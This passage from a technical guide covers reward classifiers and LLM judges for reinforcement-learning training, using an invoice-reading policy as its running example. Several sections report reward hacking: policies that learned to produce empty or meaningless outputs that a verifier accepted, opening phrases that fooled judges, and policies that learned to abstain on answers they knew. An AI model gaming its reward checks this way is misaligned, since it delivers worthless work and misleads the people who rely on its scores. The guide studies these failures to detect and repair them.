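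Sun and colleagues checked their training data for overlap with the benchmark by measuring how similar each training instruction was to every benchmark instruction, and found none. This method works for varied tasks, but it would flag too many invoices because two from the same supplier may differ by only a few characters. It is simpler and safer to put all of a supplier's invoices in either the training set or the test set.

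The test should also count the pairs in which the classifier judges both the original and its edit correctly. A classifier that passes everything is right on half the outputs but on none of the pairs. A classifier that is right on 90 of 100 originals and 90 of their 100 edits could be right on both in as few as 80 pairs or as many as 90. In the crossed design with two outputs and two schemas, the engineer should count the sets where all four verdicts are right. Random guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time.

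To test how the classifier will perform in use, the engineer needs a random sample of outputs that the policy generated, because edited examples can't establish this. The sample should be labelled by people who can't see the classifier's predictions, with two people labelling each difficult case. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, all three annotators agreed on only 75% of the cases, and senior reviewers settled or discarded the rest.

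The sample has to be large enough to contain many failures. If a tenth of the outputs fail, a sample of 2,000 includes about 200 failures. If the classifier passes 20 of them, its estimated false-positive rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 15%. The engineer should set the threshold on half of the sample and save the other half for the final test, which widens the interval because the test then includes only about 100 failures.

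### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if, among outputs that score about 0.8, about 80% comply. To check this, the engineer groups the human-labelled outputs by score and compares each group's mean score with the share that comply:

| Mean score | Outputs | Share that comply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 500 | 90% | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 45% | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 300 | 8% | 0.03 |

The average difference, weighted by the number of outputs, is the expected calibration error. Here it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.064. The middle group matters most, because a threshold of 0.5 would pass outputs that are more likely to fail than to comply.

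The engineer can often fix this without retraining by replacing *q* with σ(*az* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are two numbers fitted on labelled outputs. If *a* is positive, the outputs keep the same ranking. Good ranking and good calibration are separate properties. When Sun and colleagues had judges rate the quality of successful runs, the judges were better at ranking the runs than at assigning the ratings.

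Calibration also depends on what share of outputs comply. Suppose half of the training set complies, and an output that scores 0.5 has a 50% chance of complying. If compliant and noncompliant outputs each look as they did in training, but 90% of the policy's outputs comply, an output with the same score has a 90% chance of complying, or a 10% chance if only 10% of the policy's outputs comply.

### How the compliance rate affects reward precision

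Two error rates describe a classifier with a fixed threshold. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of compliant outputs that it passes. Specificity is the share of non-compliant outputs that it fails. If a share *p* of the outputs comply, then

reward precision = *p* × sensitivity ÷ (*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity))

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs and a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

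| Share that comply | Compliant outputs rewarded | Non-compliant outputs rewarded | Reward precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 855 | 10 | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| 10% | 95 | 90 | 51.4% | 90.5% |
| 2% | 19 | 98 | 16.2% | 90.1% |

Accuracy barely changes with the share of outputs that comply, but when only a tenth comply, almost half of the rewards go to noncompliant outputs. A test set with equal numbers of compliant and noncompliant outputs would not reveal this. The engineer should report sensitivity and specificity, then calculate reward precision for the compliance rates expected during training.

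Low precision doesn't necessarily point training in the wrong direction. With rewards of 1 and 0, a compliant output earns 0.95 on average, which is the sensitivity. A non-compliant output earns 0.10, or one minus the specificity. So

expected reward gap = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

The gap between the classifier's pass rates for compliant and non-compliant outputs doesn't depend on how many outputs comply. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a scorer's errors multiply the training signal by this same gap, known as Youden's index. At a gap of zero, the reward contains no information about compliance, and below zero it favours non-compliant outputs.

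*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports tests that added random errors to the rewards of a policy that writes code. The policy's best average unit-test reward was 0.892 with both error rates at 5% (a gap of 0.9), 0.869 with both at 30% (a gap of 0.4), and 0.781 with both at 50% (a gap of zero). A gap of 0.4 therefore kept most of the benefit, though all the runs used the same random seed.

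This tolerance applies to random errors. If the classifier always passes quoted totals, an output with that fault earns 1, while a compliant output earns 0.95 on average. The gap for that fault is therefore −0.05, even though the overall gap is 0.85. The engineer should report specificity separately for each kind of fault.

### Choosing the threshold and checking it again

A higher threshold raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. The best compromise depends partly on how many outputs comply, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If a share *r* of the outputs pass, that standard deviation is √(*r*(1 − *r*)) in a large group. Compared with a perfect scorer, the classifier preserves this fraction of the difference in advantage between compliant and non-compliant outputs:

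signal kept = gap × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) ÷ √(*r*(1 − *r*))

The table gives an invented example with three thresholds:

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Gap | Signal kept, 10% comply | Signal kept, 50% comply | Signal kept, 90% comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98% | 75% | 0.73 | 47% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 90% | 0.85 | 66% | 85% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 98% | 0.78 | 79% | 79% | 52% |

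A strict threshold is best while few outputs comply, because a looser one could produce as many false passes as correct ones, or more. Once most outputs comply, a strict threshold wrongly fails too many of them. The engineer shouldn't necessarily keep lowering the threshold as the policy improves, though, because this calculation assumes that errors are random. A lower threshold also lets through more systematic errors, which a policy can learn to exploit.

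It also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but they can change even if the classifier doesn't. Suppose 80% of the policy's early failures are easy to spot, such as missing braces, and the classifier catches 99% of them. The other 20% are subtle, and it catches 54%. Its overall specificity is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90%. Training soon removes the easy failures, so specificity falls to 54% and the reward gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. Similarly, OS-Shepherd-9B catches 86.0% of failures on the full test set but 57.6% on the hard one.

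For this reason, the engineer should regularly label a fresh sample of outputs during training, recalculate both error rates and adjust the threshold if needed. The sample has to include outputs the classifier rejected as well as those it passed, since a new but valid way of writing an answer will show up among the rejected ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the false-negative rate during training, using an appeals process for the verifier's decisions. For the invoice reader, the engineer could send a few rejected outputs from each batch to a large judge model and have a person check those the judge passes.

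## What does a policy learn from a flawed scorer?

A scorer's accuracy on a fixed test isn't enough to predict how well it will work as a reward, because training makes the policy produce more of the outputs that the scorer accepts, including those it accepts wrongly. Suppose the invoice reader's policy produces a particular worthless output once in 10,000 attempts, and the classifier always passes it. A test set of 2,000 outputs has only an 18% chance of containing one. But if training samples eight outputs for each of 128 invoices per step, the worthless output appears about every ten steps. When the other seven outputs in its group fail, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65. That makes it more likely, so the policy samples it more often and GRPO rewards it again.

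### Better on a test, worse as a reward

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested scorers that compare a mathematical answer with a reference, first on fixed responses and then in training. GPT-4o labelled the 8,000 fixed responses, and its labels agreed closely with human ones (Cohen's kappa of 0.93).

Rule checkers were almost always right when they accepted an answer, but they rejected many correct answers written in unfamiliar forms. They did this more often when a stronger model wrote the answers. On Skywork-OR1, a dataset of difficult problems, using a language model as the verifier raised recall from 84% to 92%.

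Huang and colleagues then used several scorers to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen policy. The rule checker checked each answer first, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the ones it rejected. They tried this model as released and after fine-tuning it to verify answers. The table gives its precision and recall on the rejected answers.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Trained policy's average on six benchmarks |
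|---|---|---|---|
| rule checker alone | – | – | 55.0 |
| with the model as released | 68% | 49% | 57.3 |
| with the fine-tuned model | 73% | 62% | 55.6 |

Fine-tuning made the verifier more accurate on the test but less useful as a reward. After about 450 steps, the reward from the fine-tuned verifier rose sharply, while GPT-4o's scores for the policy's outputs fell. The policy had learned to produce outputs with no answer, some nearly empty and others long and meaningless. The 55.6 comes from the policy's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage.

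Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of deceptive or empty output and measured how often each verifier accepted them. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 35% of one kind, compared with 22% before fine-tuning. But the verifier as released also accepted 24% of the near-empty outputs, and the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suggest the policy wasn't strong enough to do so. A training run without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that a scorer is safe to use with a stronger policy.

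The xVerify models, which return a verdict without writing out reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the main kinds of deceptive output. In a training run with the three-billion-parameter version, the average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this type because they write no reasoning for a deceptive output to influence. This is encouraging for small classifiers, which also return only a label or a score. But xVerify's training data also differed from that of the verifier that failed, and included many unusual answer formats, so we can't tell how much of its resistance comes from skipping the reasoning.

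### A score that covers only part of the task

A scorer that is always right can also do harm if it measures only part of the task. In one small experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model had to solve grade-school maths problems and put each answer between two tags. When the model was rewarded only for the tags, its format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 over 100 steps, while its accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Accuracy had already dropped to 0.060 by step 20.

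Rewarding only the answer had the opposite effect, raising accuracy from 0.258 to 0.335 and lowering format compliance from 0.390 to 0.062. A reward that weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3 improved both, with accuracy at 0.325 and format compliance at 0.838. These are single runs with 100 training problems, so the exact figures could easily change with another random seed.

If a schema validator were the invoice reader's only scorer, the policy could earn full marks by returning the same valid object for every invoice. The format gate avoids this as long as outputs that pass it are also rewarded for their content.

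### Empty outputs as training data

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same weakness when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's outputs had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained an opening phrase but no solution. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, kept accepting them even though its prompt included the reference answer.

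They fixed the problem by adding training data. They started with 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a yes-or-no label from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled 20,000 of these, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to each question, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. This sentence usually restates the task without solving anything, so they labelled all 20,000 new examples "no". They then fine-tuned models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, called Master-RMs, on all 180,000 examples.

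The test used ten empty responses to questions from five datasets. None of the ten appeared in the added training data. Comparison with an earlier model, fine-tuned from the same seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on the original 160,000 examples, shows what the added data contributed.

| Seven-billion-parameter model | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for any response and dataset |
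|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| fine-tuned on 160,000 ordinary examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Master-RM, with 20,000 empty negatives added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the problem, and the empty negatives removed most of what was left. The empty negatives did little harm to normal judgements, since the two fine-tuned models agreed with people about equally well (a kappa of 0.91 without them and 0.90 with them).

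Step-by-step reasoning and majority voting, two common ways of improving a judge, were unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues used both with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, taking the majority of five verdicts, it accepted 40.4% of the empty responses, up from 12.6%. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on average but still accepted 50.9%.

The same data method takes little work for the invoice reader. An engineer could add empty objects, opening sentences with no JSON after them, and repeated punctuation, and the validator would label them all. For an abstention classifier, a reply as short as "Not stated" can be correct, so the training set should also include short, valid abstentions. Otherwise, the classifier may learn to reject anything brief.

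These results come from fixed responses, so they show that the repair works on unfamiliar examples of a known weakness, but not whether a policy in training would find a different weakness.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

A policy can exploit a scorer's errors only if they follow a pattern. When the reward only separates right from wrong, random errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it as long as the reward gap in *Checking the Checkers* stays above zero.

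A fixed reward for abstaining changes this, because the policy now compares an uncertain reward with a certain one. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the scorer accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5, a policy that is right with probability *p* does better by answering when

*p* > (0.5 − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

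Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, used these rewards in 814 training runs. They trained a Qwen model with seven billion parameters and a Llama model with eight billion to answer short factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". Each run had 750 training questions and about as many new ones for testing. They compared several kinds of scorer:

- an answer key, with or without random errors
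- five LLM judges of 8 to 13 billion parameters, which saw the question and the answer but no reference
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, also without a reference
- one of the five judges with the reference answer in its prompt
- scorers with errors that Yue and Vance had placed by hand
- the untrained policy's own majority answer

Each judge returned a probability that the answer was correct. With a threshold of 0.5, one judge, a 9B Qwen model, accepted so many wrong answers that the policies hardly learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted only about 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

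The table applies the formula to this judge's measured error rates on one dataset, and to a hypothetical scorer with random errors.

| Scorer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answering pays when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| hypothetical, wrong 30% of the time either way | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5, Qwen policy | 90% | 33% | 30% |
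| Qwen judge, strictest setting, Qwen policy | 53% | 2% | 94% |
| Qwen judge, strictest setting, Llama policy | 44% | 2% | never |

If a scorer accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones, the training signal is weaker, but the confidence level above which answering earns more than abstaining stays the same. A scorer whose only errors are false acceptances encourages the policy to guess. If its only errors are false rejections, it encourages abstaining, and once it rejects more than half of the right answers, even a policy that is always right earns more by abstaining.

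An answer key can have this problem too. On one dataset of search questions, the key matched answers against a few short strings and rejected 37–39% of those that a more careful check counted as right. If the key accepted no wrong answers, answering would earn more reward on average than abstaining only when the policy's chance of being right was above about 80%. The Llama policies trained with this key abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of the six Qwen runs ended with a policy that abstained on every question.

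The last row of the table assumes that the judge is equally likely to reject any right answer. If that were true, the Llama policy should have stopped answering, but it still answered 39% of new questions. The judge's rejections were concentrated on certain kinds of question.

### Twelve verdicts and a lost category

Of the 750 training questions in one dataset, 17 asked for the capital of a former state, such as the Roman Republic. The untrained Llama policy answered 12 of them correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge accepted only answers to which it gave a probability above 0.98, and it rejected 11 of those 12. It rejected "Rome", for example, despite giving it a probability of 0.96.

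Yue and Vance tested how far the effect spread by asking for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, none of which appeared in training. Before training, the Llama policy correctly answered 187 of the questions about former states and all 65 about present-day ones. After training with the judge, it abstained on 98% of those 187 questions but on only 1% of the present-day ones.

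The policy could still answer most of the questions it had been abstaining on. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right capital for 94% of them.

To test whether those few training verdicts were the cause, they then built a scorer that copied another judge's rejections and changed only its verdicts on the twelve correct answers about former states. Each figure in the table is the average of two runs.

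| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama: known former capitals lost | Qwen: known former capitals lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Strictness alone caused some of the loss, as the first row shows, but a handful of verdicts caused most of it. The effect was even clearer with a more lenient scorer that accepted as many answers as the answer key did. When this scorer accepted all twelve, the Llama policy abstained on 5% of the former capitals it had known, compared with 90% when the scorer rejected all twelve. The policy's overall abstention rate was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second, so an engineer watching only that rate would have missed the change.

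The policies also exaggerated the judges' tendencies. Among the capitals that Llama knew, one judge rejected 84% of the former capitals and 46% of the current ones. The policy trained with that judge abstained on 89% of the former capitals and 5% of the current ones.

The reward values partly explain this. If the judge accepts 16% of correct answers to one kind of question, answering earns at most 0.16 on average, while abstaining earns 0.5. If it accepts 54%, answering earns more. A policy that can recognize the kind of question but can't predict the judge's verdict on each answer does best by always abstaining in the first case and always answering in the second.

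This can't be the whole explanation. With four of the twelve right answers rejected, answering still earns 0.67 on average, yet the Llama policy stopped answering 85% of the category. Yue and Vance also tried and failed to predict the differences between judges from expected rewards.

A vote of five judges didn't help either. At the same strictness, the majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies lost 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals. The judges came from different companies, but when one rejected a right answer on this dataset, at least two of three others usually did too.

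Llama policies trained with strict judges also abstained on new questions that asked which country a place is in. They did so on 83% of the questions that the untrained policy had answered correctly with near certainty, compared with 42% for policies trained with random rejections of similar strictness and 3% for those trained with the answer key. The capital and country questions come from one dataset, and all the policies answered short questions from memory. An invoice reader has the document to work from, so the same thing may not happen. But if a classifier accepted only dates that appear on the invoice, it would reject every due date that the policy had correctly calculated from payment terms, and the policy could learn to return `null` for all such invoices.

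### Which errors spread

A scorer's errors on individual answers mostly affected only those answers. Yue and Vance built a scorer that accepted 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash function so that there was no pattern to learn. By the end of training, it accepted 83–85% of the policy's wrong answers to training questions, because the policy had memorized which ones earned a reward. On new questions, it accepted 35–36% of the policy's wrong answers, as expected by chance.

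For several kinds of error, carryover was measured by dividing the effect on new questions by the effect on training questions. A ratio of 0 means nothing carried over, and a ratio of 1 means everything did.

| Error in the scorer | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| accepts arbitrary wrong answers | 0.01 |
| accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| rejects right answers, as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
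| accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| rejects most right answers to certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A scoring error spreads if the policy can recognize the pattern behind it on a new prompt. Errors in scoring format are therefore especially serious for the invoice reader. The policy can put the total in quotation marks on any invoice, so if the classifier accepts quoted totals in training, the policy will probably learn to write them everywhere.

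Correct knowledge about single answers didn't carry over to new questions either. Yue and Vance compared the trained policies with a rule under which the untrained policy samples 32 answers to each question and abstains where they disagree most. Even policies trained with the answer key, Sonnet or the judge with the reference answer chose which questions to answer about as well as this rule, with average differences of −0.8, 0.3 and 1.0 points on a 100-point scale. On new questions, the scorer's knowledge corrected about one answer in a hundred. Training did save computation, because the trained policy needed one attempt instead of 32.

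All these runs used a fairly strong penalty for moving away from the untrained policy. Without it, far more of the answers to new questions changed, and two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy. The finding that errors stay local may therefore depend on that penalty.

### The policy's own majority answer as the scorer

If little of a scorer's knowledge carries over to new questions, a scorer with no knowledge might work almost as well. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they treated that answer as correct during training. Otherwise, the policy could earn a reward only by abstaining. This took 24,000 short samples and no labels, while using a judge required as many as 30,720 verdicts per run.

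The policies trained this way scored on average only 0.2 points below those trained with the answer key, across two policies and three datasets. The scale gives 100 points for every right answer and 50 for every abstention. The policies also abstained on only 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the former capitals they had known. None of these 18 runs ended with a policy that always abstained.

The method depends on how well agreement predicts correctness. For the Qwen policy on one trivia dataset, answers were right at least half the time only when 29 or more of the 32 samples agreed. A cut-off of 20 therefore rewarded many wrong answers, and the policy scored 3.4 points below the one trained with the answer key. Raising the cut-off to 27 fixed this, but finding the right value requires labelled questions. Even with 100 labelled questions, the estimated cut-off for this policy could fall anywhere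 from 15 to 31.

Stronger scorers still produced better policies. Policies trained with Sonnet as the scorer scored 2.0 points higher on average than those trained with their own majority answers, and the judge with the reference answer added 3.1 points.

Using the policy's majority answer as the label would fail on invoices that the policy consistently misreads. If it reads "12/06/2026" on an invoice from Lyon as 6 December in 30 of 32 samples, that date becomes the label, even though the correct date is 12 June. An engineer could use the majority answer for invoices where mistakes vary between samples, and get human labels for known problems such as date order.

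### How a policy stops answering altogether

The most extreme failure is a policy that abstains on everything, including what it knows. Suppose a correct date earns 1, `null` earns 0 and a wrong date earns −1. GRPO might sample these groups for a difficult but dated invoice:

| Stage of training | Outputs | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| early | two `null`, two wrong dates | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 1, 1, −1, −1 |
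| later | four `null` | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Training on the early group makes `null` more likely. Once all four outputs are `null`, their rewards are equal and the group no longer changes the policy. If the engineer then changes the reward for `null` on a dated invoice to −1, all four outputs get −1 and the advantages are still zero. The new reward can't change the policy unless at least one output contains a date.

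Gao and colleagues saw this with a Llama policy on questions people had typed into a search engine. Among the groups that could teach the policy when to abstain, the most common early in training were those with only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstention rate rose quickly and accuracy fell. In the run with the smallest batches, the policy soon abstained on every question.

KARL, the proposed fix, sets the reward for abstaining separately for each group of outputs. Abstaining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one output in the group is right, and 1 if none is. Training also has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward, so that groups without a right answer have no effect and the policy can improve its answers before it learns to abstain. In the second, every question uses the new reward.

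| Training of the Llama policy | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| KARL, new reward from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| KARL, only right-or-wrong reward in the first stage | 55.5% | 0.0% | 44.5% |

In the last row, the first stage removed abstention completely. The second stage couldn't bring it back because the policy no longer sampled any abstentions to reward.

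Gao and colleagues conclude that KARL offers the best balance, but that depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with the fixed rewards, KARL produced 7.8 points more right answers and 5.2 points more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. For their Qwen policy, the limit was about 0.75 times. For invoices, where paying on the wrong day might cost three times as much as a correct date is worth, the fixed rewards would have been the better choice in both cases.

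KARL also treats a question as known if at least one output in the group is right. Suppose the policy is right one time in ten, and a group contains seven dates and one `null`. At least one date will be right 52% of the time, and the sensible `null` then earns −1. Gao and colleagues also mention as limits that the switch between stages follows a fixed schedule and that the three reward values suit short answers better than long ones.

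### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse

One might expect GRPO's penalty for moving away from the original policy, called the KL penalty, to stop the policy from giving up answering. Che and colleagues explain why it may not. Let *a* be the probability that the policy answers, *v* the log-odds of answering, *v*₀ their value before training, and *β* the weight of the penalty. If abstaining earns 0, then in their simplified model the push on *v* from one prompt is

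push = *a*(1 − *a*) × [average reward for answering − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)]

The second term in the brackets pulls the policy back towards the original policy. It grows as the policy moves away, but the factor in front shrinks both terms. When *a* falls from 50% to 1%, the factor drops from 0.25 to about 0.01, so the penalty loses most of its effect just when it is needed.

According to Che and colleagues, collapse in this model occurs only if answering every prompt loses reward on average, abstaining is an output the policy chooses, and the prompts share parameters. Shared parameters matter because they let training on hard prompts lower the probability of answering easy ones, which would otherwise keep rising.

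The average reward keeps rising as a policy collapses into never answering, so the reward curve doesn't reveal the problem. Suppose a correct date scores 1, a wrong date scores −3, and an abstention scores 0. If the policy's dates are right 60% of the time, answering scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average. A policy that answers 88% of invoices therefore averages −0.53 per invoice, and one that never answers averages 0.

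Discarding groups with equal rewards and sampling new ones, a common way to avoid wasted updates, doesn't solve the problem. In the analysis by Che and colleagues, this speeds up the collapse per update, though not per sampled output. They show that reversing the direction of the KL penalty would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the probability of answering approached zero.

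Their main repair removes abstention from training. The policy always gives an answer and a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. It earns a reward for a correct answer plus

confidence reward = 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A policy that is right 60% of the time earns 0.76 on average by reporting 0.6, compared with 0.60 for reporting 1 and 0.40 for reporting 0. Honest reporting pays best. After training, a program turns any answer with a confidence below the chosen threshold into an abstention, so the engineer can change the threshold without training again.

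Che and colleagues report that a model with 1.5 billion parameters collapsed within ten updates under the original rewards, on questions it could still solve. They also report that training it to state its confidence improved accuracy, coverage and calibration. Their proofs cover a much simpler model, and the extension to whole sequences assumes separate parameters for answering and abstaining, which an ordinary language model doesn't have. A model with seven billion parameters eventually started answering again, but they ran it only once.

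The repair also needs a reliable scorer. If the scorer rejects 38% of right answers at random, a policy that is always right does best by reporting a confidence of 0.62. With a threshold of 0.75, the program would then discard every answer.

### What to monitor by category

A policy can stop answering for a small category of inputs without much effect on the overall figures. If 20 of 1,000 invoices use French payment terms and the policy starts to return `null` for all of them, the overall abstention rate rises by only two points. For the invoice reader, useful categories to check separately include how the invoice states the due date (as a date, as payment terms or not at all), the supplier's country, the language and the layout.

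Yue and Vance recommend using the scorer, before training, to check the answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, and counting the rejections in each category. If the scorer rejects most of the answers in a category, the policy is likely to learn to abstain there. This worked fairly well for Llama with the strictest judges, where the rankings of categories by rejections and by later abstentions had a correlation of 0.65. With more lenient judges, the correlation was only 0.14.

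The categories also have to be narrow enough. Capital questions had the lowest rejection rate of the ten categories because most were about familiar countries, and this hid the problem with questions about former states. The engineer should read a sample of the rejected answers in each category and split the category if those answers have something in common.

During training, the engineer should record these figures for each category at every checkpoint:

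- **Correct, wrong and `null` outputs**, separately for invoices with and without a due date. A rising `null` rate on dated invoices is the clearest sign of a lost category.
- **The scorer's pass rate and an independent one.** Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check outputs for 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and the exploit showed up as a growing difference between the two rates. People should check some of the outputs as well, since two models can share a weakness.
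- **Groups with equal rewards**, divided into all correct, all wrong and all `null`. The first kind is harmless, but a growing share of all-`null` groups on dated invoices means that the policy is losing the chance to recover.
- **Output length and repeated text.** Exploits often make outputs much shorter or more alike.

Rare categories need extra test invoices because even if the policy still answers all 30 test invoices in a category, the true rate of lost answers could be as high as 10%.

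When dates start to disappear from a category of invoices, the engineer can block `null` during generation to see what date the policy gives instead. If the dates are right, the scorer has taught the policy to withhold them, and the engineer should correct the scorer's verdicts for that category. Yue and Vance's policies, for example, still knew the former capitals. If the dates are wrong, the policy has also lost the ability to give them. The Qwen policies that had collapsed completely on the search questions got only 4% right when forced to answer, compared with 26% before training. In either case, it's probably best to restart from a checkpoint that still writes dates on those invoices, because GRPO can't reward a date that the policy never samples.

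## When does a small classifier beat a parser or an LLM judge?

A small classifier is worth building if it can judge something a rule checker can't, and do so more cheaply or more accurately than an LLM judge. The most direct comparison comes from Zeng and colleagues, who trained the same policies with rules alone, with rules and an LLM judge, and with rules and small classifiers, which they call TinyJudge.

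### How TinyJudge works

The project began with an LLM judge that brought no clear improvement in benchmark scores. Code checked the hard constraints in the training prompts, and Qwen3-32B judged the soft ones, which made up about 78% of the data. A 7B Qwen policy averaged 57.3% on five instruction-following benchmarks when trained on both kinds and 57.9% when trained only on hard constraints. For three other policies, the two averages were within half a point of each other. Training on soft constraints alone produced the highest rewards but the lowest benchmark average of the three training setups (55.2%), which suggests that the policy had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

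Zeng and colleagues then divided the soft constraints into seven types and trained a separate policy on each. Style, structure and semantic constraints raised the score on CFBench, a benchmark that mixes hard and soft constraints, from 44% to 49% or 50%. The other four types raised it to between 45% and 47%. They kept the best three and built a classifier for each:

1. Gemini 3.0 Pro adds a soft constraint to an existing prompt.
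2. Three models of different sizes answer the prompt, so the responses include the mistakes of weak and strong models.
3. Gemini labels each response according to whether it meets the constraint.
4. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters learns to return that label, with its reasoning mode turned off.

During training, code still checks the hard constraints, and the total reward is

reward = share of hard constraints met + share of soft constraints met

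Each half has the same weight, however many constraints it contains. If a prompt has four hard constraints and one soft one, breaking a hard constraint lowers the score by 0.25 and breaking the soft one lowers it by 1. For the invoice reader, this formula could penalize an impolite note four times as much as a total in quotation marks. The formula also has no format gate, so an output that doesn't parse can still get points for its tone.

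### Where the speed comes from

The table gives the average time to score one response, and the time for 100 training steps on 64 accelerator chips.

| Scorer for soft constraints | Time per response | 100 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| none (rules only) | 32 ms | 6.9 hours |
| three classifiers, 0.6 billion parameters each | 69 ms | 8.1 hours |
| three classifiers, 1.7 billion each | 81 ms | 8.6 hours |
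| three classifiers, 4 billion each | 59 ms | 7.5 hours |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 108 ms | 11.8 hours |
| Qwen3-8B | 302 ms | 20.4 hours |
| Qwen3-32B | 360 ms | 23.4 hours |
| QwQ-32B | 412 ms | 25.8 hours |

Zeng and colleagues report that their method makes training three times as fast, which is true compared with using Qwen3-32B as the judge. Compared with using Qwen2.5-32B, a judge of the same size, the smallest classifiers make training only about 1.5 times as fast.

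Model size explains little of the difference in speed. Qwen3-8B took almost three times as long per response as Qwen2.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters, probably because Qwen3 and QwQ write out their reasoning before giving a verdict and Qwen2.5 doesn't. An engineer whose judge is too slow could first prompt it for a one-word verdict and measure how much accuracy drops. The four-billion-parameter classifiers were also slightly faster than the smallest ones, so gaps of 10 or 20 milliseconds probably reflect the hardware and its load.

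### How much the classifiers added

TinyJudge raised the seven-billion-parameter policy's average by about ten points, but rules alone account for more than half of that.

| Training | 7-billion policy | 32-billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| none | 51.6% | 62.0% |
| rules for hard constraints only | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| rules, with Qwen3-32B for the three soft types | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| rules, with three 0.6-billion classifiers | 61.5% | 68.6% |

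The classifiers' own contribution, the last row minus the second, is just under four points for both policies. For the smaller policy, the biggest gain over rules alone was 6.0 points on Multi-IF, which has only hard constraints. The gain was 1.9 points on FollowBench, which includes soft ones. Code checks the constraints in Multi-IF, so the classifiers can't have helped there by judging them, and whatever the policy learned from them must have carried over to other kinds of instruction. The two runs also used different sets of constraints, which could explain part of the gain.

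Separate classifiers worked better than a shared one. The next table gives the policy's average on IFEval and CFBench after training with different arrangements.

| Arrangement | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| one classifier for each of the three types | 67.4% | 68.8% |
| one classifier shared by the three types | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| one classifier for all the soft constraints | 62.4% | 63.9% |

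The first row has an unfair advantage because three models have three times as many parameters as one. A fairer comparison is between three 0.6-billion-parameter classifiers (68.4%) and one 1.7-billion-parameter classifier shared across the same constraint types (65.5%), since the total parameter counts are almost equal. The specialists still lead by about three points, but Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that every new type of constraint needs its own data and training run.

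### Precise according to whom?

Zeng and colleagues measured precision in two ways. In the first, researchers labelled responses to 100 prompts with hard constraints and 100 with soft ones. Each judge assessed a prompt's constraints either all together or one at a time.

| Scorer | Precision on hard constraints | Precision on soft constraints |
|---|---|---|
| rule checker | 96.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all together | 86.0% | 86.3% |
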